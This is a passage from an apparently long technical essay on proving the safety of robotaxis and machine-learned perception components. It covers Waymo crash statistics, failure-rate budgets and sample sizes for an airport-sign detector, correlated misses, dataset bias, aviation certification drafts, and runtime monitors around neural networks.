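The comparison has weaknesses, but none seems large enough to reverse its result. Waymo raises the human injury figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without that correction, its cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The human drivers include drunk drivers and people in old cars, but a Swiss Re and Waymo study of insurance claims found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

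An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's robotaxis crashed less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception. Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes there, so the two analyses may count different crashes.

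The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately and says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. If there had been no fatal crashes, the upper limit on the rate would be 3 ÷ 13.6 million hours, or 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about twice the EU's indicative figure for deaths. One fatal crash would raise the limit to 3.5 × 10⁻⁷. To support a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, Waymo would have to drive about 600 million miles without a fatal crash. For 10⁻⁹, it would need 60 billion miles, or roughly 230 years at five million miles a week.

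Driving Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles without a death would therefore show only that the cars were no worse than the national average, which includes motorways and country roads. Waymo advises against using that average because crash rates vary so much from place to place.

### After a software update

The 271 million miles also come from many versions of the software. Waymo pools the data because splitting it would leave too few crashes in each group. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure the service's effect on road safety so far, but it does not show that the current version is as safe as the average of its predecessors. Waymo relies on a separate approval process and safety case for each release.

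Fleet data can show fairly quickly whether a new release increases common harms. At five million miles a week, Waymo's cars log about two million hours in eight weeks. If the new version were only as good as a human driver, Waymo would expect about 150 injury crashes in that time, including eight or nine serious ones. At its past rate, it would expect 27, with fewer than one serious. An update that bad would be obvious, probably well before the eight weeks ended. But if the update had raised the risk of a fatal crash from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ per hour, there would still be about an 80% chance of seeing no fatal crashes in those eight weeks.

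To use evidence from an older version of the software, an assessor needs a reason to believe that the change did no harm. Suppose the old version's record supports 95% confidence that its failure rate is below the limit, and engineers are 90% confident that the new version is no worse. Confidence that the new version's failure rate is below the limit is then at least 85%, because the two doubts add up to no more than 15%. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that uses assumptions of this kind in conservative Bayesian inference. The difficulty is justifying the 90%. Higher confidence might be reasonable for a corrected map label, but a retrained vision system could change the car's behaviour in situations that the engineers did not intend to affect.

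Evidence can also stop applying when the software stays the same but its operating conditions change, as happened when Ariane 5 reused navigation software from Ariane 4. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and covers cities with no appreciable snow, so it is weak evidence of how the same cars would perform on an icy freeway.

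## Failure-rate limits for machine-learned components

A learned component, such as a robotaxi's vision system, is a model trained on data together with the processing around it. Engineers give conventional software no failure rate, because they try to remove every error from it, but they expect a learned component to produce some wrong outputs. They measure how often the model is wrong on test images that they did not use in training. If a sign detector misses signs in 10% of test images, that 10% looks like a number engineers could enter in a fault tree.

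### An airport-sign detector

Pai tries this with an emergency braking system for taxiing airplanes. A neural network searches video from a forward-facing camera for "No Entry" signs, and the system warns the pilots if they approach one. The pilots are still responsible for spotting the signs, so a missing warning is only a minor failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

The detector's failure-rate objective comes from an earlier study by Dmitriev and colleagues, who allowed 4 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per flight. An average flight passes two signs, so the limit for each approach to a sign is 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one miss in 5,000.

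An airplane taxiing at 30 knots needs about 66 metres to stop if the pilot takes three seconds to react and then brakes hard. The detector has to work from 85 metres away, so it has about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to find the sign. It processes 12 images in that time. The system registers the sign if the network finds it in at least six of them, so it misses the sign only if the network fails on seven or more.

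Suppose the network misses the sign in any one image with probability p, and that the 12 results are independent. The probability of missing the sign altogether is then:

P = sum of C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12

C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. If p is 10%, P is 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the objective. P reaches the objective when p is about 12.4%. Pai therefore requires the network to miss the sign in at most 10% of images, which leaves a small margin.

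Dmitriev and colleagues used a cruder approximation than Pai's formula and allowed 19% misses with a threshold of five detections. By Pai's formula, their detector would miss 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ of signs, twice the objective.

To decide how many test images are enough, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured average is likely to be from the true one:

n ≥ ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable difference between the measured and true miss rates, and δ is the chance that the test is off by more than ε. Pai sets ε at 0.012, half the gap between 10% and 12.4%, and δ at 1 in 1,000. The test then requires 26,393 independent images, which a company could realistically collect.

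### Misses that come together

Twelve images taken within 1.2 seconds show the same sign in the same light through the same lens. Glare that hides the sign in the first image will probably hide it in the second. Pai acknowledges that the images are a correlated series that does not meet the formula's independence condition.

The table shows what happens if the network sometimes misses the sign in all 12 images of an approach. In every row, the network still misses 10% of images on average, and its other misses are independent.

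| Share of approaches in which the network misses all 12 images | Probability of missing the sign | Compared with the objective |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | A quarter |
| 0.01% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | Three quarters |
| 0.1% | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 5 times |
| 1% | 0.01 | 50 times |
| 10% | 0.1 | 500 times |

In the last row, the network finds a sign either in all of its images or in none. It exactly meets the requirement for single images, but the system misses one sign in ten. The system would do even worse if the network missed the same 10% of images but always in groups of seven, which is just enough to miss a sign. It would then miss about one sign in six.

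The error is on the unsafe side because several misses have to happen together. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) proves the general rule that, if failures tend to occur together, assuming independence underestimates the probability of failure at an AND gate but overestimates it at an OR gate.

Pai defends the formula for setting requirements, not for checking them. Pai argues that random misses lie between a perfect network and one that always fails, so requirements based on random misses meet the objective "by construction." The network in the last row of the table is a counterexample because it meets the 10% requirement but fails the objective.

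A better defence is that Pai also keeps the original requirement of no more than 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per approach, and says that engineers must verify it with realistic, correlated images. The network in the last row would fail that test almost immediately. Pai also requires that the network miss no more than 18.7% of the images in a set of 12, but this is less useful because a network with independent misses at the permitted 10% rate would violate it on about one approach in nine.

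Testing whole approaches also takes only about 30% more work than testing images, if only one image from each approach counts as independent. Pai's 26,393 images would then require 26,393 approaches. Showing directly that the system misses no more than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of signs, with the same 99.9% confidence, takes about 34,500 approaches without a miss. Engineers then don't need to assume anything about how the 12 images are related. The approaches must still be independent of each other, so driving past one sign 34,500 times on a sunny day would not be enough.

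Engineers need a confidence bound as well as a measured failure rate, whichever unit they count. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the example of an estimated failure rate of 0.003 and a limit of 0.001. If the estimate comes from three missed signs in 1,000 approaches, it is weak evidence that the system exceeds the limit, because a system exactly at the limit would miss three or more about 8% of the time. Thirty missed signs in 10,000 approaches give the same estimate but leave almost no doubt that the system exceeds the limit.

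### The same method at a catastrophic limit

Suppose a missed sign were catastrophic and the objective were 10⁻⁹ per approach. With the same six-out-of-12 rule, the network could miss 2.0% of images under Pai's formula. If engineers required a miss rate of 1.6% and again used half the gap between the two rates as the tolerance, they would need about 950,000 independent test images. A good network could meet that requirement, and a large company could collect the images.

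It seems unlikely that a million images could establish a failure probability of one in a billion. Nearly all of the apparent evidence comes from the independence assumption, which turns a 2% miss rate into 10⁻⁹. If ice on the lens blinded the camera on one approach in a million, the true failure probability would be at least 10⁻⁶, a thousand times the objective. A test with one image from each of 950,000 approaches would have about a 39% chance of including no such approach, and including just one would barely change the measured miss rate.

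Without this assumption, engineers have to measure the rare event itself. The table compares two ways of doing so at 99.9% confidence. For Hoeffding's inequality, the tolerance is half the limit.

| Limit per approach | Approaches by Hoeffding's inequality | Approaches if none has a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1.5 × 10⁷ | 6.9 × 10³ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10¹¹ | 6.9 × 10⁵ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 6.9 × 10⁷ |
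| 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 6.9 × 10⁹ |

Hoeffding's inequality requires so many samples because the number grows with the square of the precision. It has to hold for any miss rate, including rates near 50%, where chance variation is much larger. Pai calls the result a pessimistic worst case and suggests that other methods could require fewer samples. The last column is the zero-failure bound, which grows only tenfold when the limit becomes ten times stricter. Even so, if airliners make 40 million flights a year and pass two signs on each, the world fleet would need about 86 years to make 6.9 billion approaches.

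### From images to collisions per hour

Limits are usually set per hour, and a camera takes many images in an hour. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) calculates that a system processing ten images a second would need to classify 99.999997% of them correctly to fail at most once in a thousand hours, the aviation limit for minor failure conditions. At the time, the best image classifiers misclassified more than one image in a hundred. Models have improved since then. The calculation also overstates the difficulty, because it treats every misclassified image as a failure of the whole system. If a car fails to detect a vehicle in one image but detects it a tenth of a second later, the error probably has no consequences.

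Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, tried to include this difference. They worked at Intel and Mobileye, and the failures in their MTBF are collisions. Their basic formula is:

collisions per hour = perception failures per hour × probability of a dangerous situation

A dangerous situation is one in which a perception failure would cause a collision. Oboril and colleagues estimated the probability of such a situation from 150 hours of drone recordings of German motorways, considering only cars that were following other vehicles. They counted a situation as dangerous if the vehicle in front was braking or the following car was less than five seconds from hitting it.

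| Speed (km/h) | Share of driving time | Probability of a dangerous situation |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 23.4% | 30.8% |
| 100–130 | 64.0% | 17.6% |
| 130–180 | 12.6% | 11.5% |

Weighting each probability by driving time gives 19.9%. (The paper also gives the total as 17.6%, but that is the figure for the middle row.) An automated car on these roads could therefore fail to detect the vehicle in front about five times for every collision.

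Human drivers on German motorways have a crash with severe or fatal injuries about once in 130,000 hours. To limit collisions to one in a million hours, an automated car may miss the vehicle in front no more than 5 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour. The traffic situation therefore allows a miss rate only five times the collision rate. To show that a car meets this limit, engineers would need 600,000 hours of recordings without a dangerous miss by the 3/t bound, or about 11 billion images at five per second.

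Oboril and colleagues also ran the calculation in the other direction, from a measured failure rate to a collision rate. They tested a published lidar-based detector on 25,200 frames (single scans) from a public dataset, equal to 1.4 hours of driving. It had severe misses in 17 frames, or 12.1 frames per hour, which the paper mislabels as per second. In their model, this rate leads to one severe collision every 25 minutes.

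The result is an illustration, not an estimate for any real car, because the detector was a research system that found only about 90% of objects, and Oboril and colleagues assumed the worst case, in which the vehicle ahead was standing still. The result also depends heavily on whether engineers count missed frames or the events that produced them. The 17 missed frames came from three events. Counting events gives 2.1 per hour and a collision every 2.3 hours, nearly six times the interval obtained by counting frames. With only three events, the 95% confidence interval for the time between collisions runs from about 50 minutes to 11 hours.

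Oboril and colleagues point out that their model gives the same failure rate for one miss lasting 500 frames as for 100 misses lasting five frames each, although the danger is quite different. At five frames per second, the long miss lasts 100 seconds and would almost certainly cause a crash in traffic, while a driverless car might recover from most of the short ones. The researchers planned to add the duration of misses to a later version. A useful failure rate would count misses that last long enough to be dangerous, and that length depends on speed and distance.

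Multiplying the two terms also assumes that perception failures are no more common in dangerous situations than elsewhere. This assumption is doubtful because heavy rain both makes vehicles harder to detect and lengthens stopping distances. In this case, collisions would be at most five times as frequent as calculated, even if every miss happened in a dangerous situation. The error could be larger where danger is rarer. If only one hour in 10,000 is dangerous, the calculated rate could be too low by a factor of 10,000.

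### Whether more images help

These sample sizes all assume that the test images are a random sample of what the component will meet in use. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) argue in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* that this is almost never true. Developers usually choose categories, such as red cars on sunny days, and fill each with images from search engines or their own cameras, so nobody knows how likely a given real scene is to be included.

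Suppose 10% of driving is at night, and a detector is wrong on 5.5% of night images and 0.5% of day images. Its true error rate is 1.0%. If only 1% of the test images are from the night, the measured rate will be about 0.55%. Testing more images in the same proportions will make the estimate more precise, but it will still be about 0.55%.

Engineers can correct for darkness because they know how much driving happens at night, but they can't correct for a feature nobody has thought to record, such as the angle of the sun on a wet sign. Goldman and Tsotsos note that these corrections need outside information, such as a census or a good random sample, and that no census of images exists.

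They also calculate that if there are 10²⁰ possible images, and the choice of test images has a correlation of 0.1 with whether the model gets them right, engineers would have to test 5 × 10¹⁹ images, half of the total, to get within five percentage points of the true accuracy. The arithmetic is correct, but the figure is misleading as a required sample size, because a bound in the same paper limits the correlation to about 0.000003 for a sample of a billion images. The result from a smaller sample could be close to the true accuracy or far from it, depending on how the engineers chose the images.

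The conclusion does not depend on the number. Bias in the choice of images limits how far the uncertainty can fall, and adding more images chosen in the same way does not change that limit. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a survey of 250,000 people, not chosen at random, that was no more accurate than a random sample of ten.

Unrepresentative data matters more as the limit becomes stricter. A bias of one percentage point would make little difference to a requirement of 10% misses per image, but for a limit of 10⁻⁷, one situation missing from the data is enough to invalidate the result, even if it arises only once in a million approaches.

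Random samples are possible in some cases. Goldman and Tsotsos give the example of every X-ray taken at one hospital during a year, which can represent the next year at that hospital if little changes. Similarly, an airline could install the sign detector on its airplanes without connecting it to the warning system, and record every approach. The recordings would be good evidence for those airports and seasons, but not for an airport with different signs. This would probably be the best available way to check Pai's figure of 2 × 10⁻⁴.

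### What regulators accept

SAE International and EUROCAE are writing the first industry standard for learned components in aviation, which will be called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Their 2025 presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, describes the seventh draft, in which a deployed model counts as software and is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified." On this view, only the hardware that runs the model has random failures, so a fault tree should contain no failure rate for the model, just as it contains none for other software.

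The draft also links safety to performance at set thresholds and to accepting some wrong outputs. The two ideas fit together only if "correct" means that the model meets its performance requirement. Pai's network could miss one image in ten and still be correct, because the requirement permits a 10% miss rate. The measured rate therefore remains essential to safety, but it is in the requirement instead of the fault tree, and somebody still has to show that 10% is low enough.

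The first edition covers only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in use. It goes no higher than assurance level C, which corresponds to major failure conditions. Manufacturers cannot use the standard for a learned component that needs level A or B because it could contribute to a more severe failure.

SAE International and EUROCAE planned to publish ED-324 in June 2026, but a first ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* committee page still listed it as a draft in late October 2026, with a new target of 31 December 2026. A study of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, should follow in mid-2027.

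EASA starts from the safety assessment. In a March 2024 concept paper, it asks manufacturers to record the safety requirements that the system's designers assign to the learned component, including performance and reliability. It also asks for a measurable bound on how much worse a model may perform on new data than in training, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. EASA's approach is closer to that of Pai, who derives a limit on misses per image from a limit on the failure condition. But Pai notes that the concept paper does not explain how to derive one from the other.

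EASA will also not accept learned components at levels A and B at first, so the practical difference is smaller than it sounds. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, give one reason the usual software checks do not carry over to neural networks. Nearly every part of a network is active on every input, so a single test can achieve 100% code coverage. The coverage rules that distinguish level A from level C in ordinary software therefore provide almost no information about a network.

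In November 2025, EASA published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA wrote it in response to the European Union's AI Act and expects it to maintain the current level of safety. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, was to apply the general framework to each area of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and advised other authorities to ask every applicant how the test evidence is linked to the safety assessment.

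A proposed third issue of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no human present. Systems without a human to correct a wrong output will tend to have more severe failure conditions, and so stricter limits.

The FAA has started with individual projects instead of a general standard. Its best-known case is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilots. Collins chose it because it was only level D, meaning a bad recommendation would have little effect. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would be acceptable. That experience is useful, but it does not show how to approve a network whose wrong outputs could destroy an airplane.

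### Putting a monitor around the component

If engineers cannot show that a learned component is reliable enough, they can add a conventional monitor that checks its outputs and overrides the dangerous ones. Suppose the component produces dangerous outputs at a rate λ and the monitor catches a share C of them. As with the search drone's monitor, the rate of dangerous outputs that the monitor misses, λ × (1 − C), must not exceed the limit. The table shows the smallest share the monitor has to catch.

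| Dangerous outputs from the component | Limit 10⁻⁵ per hour | Limit 10⁻⁷ per hour | Limit 10⁻⁹ per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 hours | 99.99% | 99.9999% | 99.999999% |
| Once in 1,000 hours | 99% | 99.99% | 99.9999% |
| Once in 100,000 hours | No monitor needed | 99% | 99.99% |

These shares are hard to demonstrate by experience. If a component produces a dangerous output once in 1,000 hours and the limit is 10⁻⁹ per hour, the monitor may miss at most one dangerous output in a million. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would require the monitor to catch three million in a row, which would take three billion hours to collect. Testing the whole system directly against the limit would take just as long. The two times are always equal, because 3 ÷ (1 − C) dangerous outputs at a rate of λ take 3 ÷ (λ × (1 − C)) hours, and λ × (1 − C) is the limit.

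A monitor makes the system safer, but it does not by itself make the safety evidence easier to get. Engineers can gather that evidence faster only if they can produce dangerous outputs more often than these occur in service, or show from the monitor's design that it will catch them.

Goldman and Tsotsos question whether faults planted in a network are realistic. Nobody knows whether planted faults are as hard to detect as natural ones.

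Arguing from the design works well if engineers can describe a dangerous output without knowing the correct one. For example, the steering-force limiter in a lane-keeping system blocks every violent command, whatever caused the network to issue it. The remaining risks are the limiter's own hardware failures and design errors, which engineers can address with the ordinary methods.

A monitor works less well for a missed sign, because it would have to know that a sign was there, which is the problem the network was supposed to solve. A second network using the same camera would be a weak monitor, because glare could make both miss the sign. If 1% of the dangerous outputs come from causes that also defeat the monitor, it can catch at most 99% of the dangerous outputs. Comparing the airplane's position with a map of closed areas might be better. The map could be out of date and the position could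 be wrong, but glare would affect neither.

Another option is a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs, such as a snow-covered sign when the training images had no snow. Lohn considers this valuable where the system has a safe state to fall back on, for example by handing control to a driver. Goldman and Tsotsos object that a car on a motorway cannot switch off its vision, and that developers evaluate these monitors with the same kind of test sets as the networks they are supposed to protect. Detecting unfamiliar inputs also does not reliably identify wrong outputs, because a network can interpret an unfamiliar image correctly or make a mistake on a familiar one.

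False alarms limit how strict any monitor can be. A monitor that checks ten outputs per second and wrongly rejects one in a million would intervene unnecessarily about once every 28 hours. That rate may be acceptable if the intervention is a warning light, but not if it is full braking.

ARP4754A allows a level C function to contribute to a catastrophic failure condition if an independent level A function can prevent that condition. A manufacturer could therefore try to get around the level C ceiling by pairing a learned component with a level A monitor. However, Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not lower a learned component's level merely because the component is part of a larger system, so the manufacturer would at least have to prove that the monitor was independent.

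Engineers can reach complete coverage in one special case. The next generation of collision-avoidance equipment for aircraft uses a table that lists the best manoeuvre for each combination of distance, direction and speed. Even a heavily reduced version of the table takes up more than two gigabytes, while a current flight management computer may have half a gigabyte of memory. A neural network can store an approximation of the table in much less space, but it gets some entries wrong.

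Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, compared the network with every entry in the table for two simplified systems. Their best networks matched at least 97% of the entries. They stored the remaining entries in a small correction table, which the computer checks before it uses the network. Together, the network and correction table reproduce every entry, and for the horizontal system they are nearly a thousand times smaller than the original table.

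The network's wrong outputs need no failure rate here because engineers have a complete list of them. However, the guarantee covers only the points in the table, and real aircraft also fly at distances and speeds between those points. An earlier version of the method checked whole ranges of values, but only for fixed speeds and a single time to closest approach. The full systems are up to 10,000 times larger than the simplified ones.

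The method requires the right answer for every possible input before training begins. For collision avoidance, the original table supplies these answers. No such table exists for images of an airport, and if one did, the network would be needed only to save memory.
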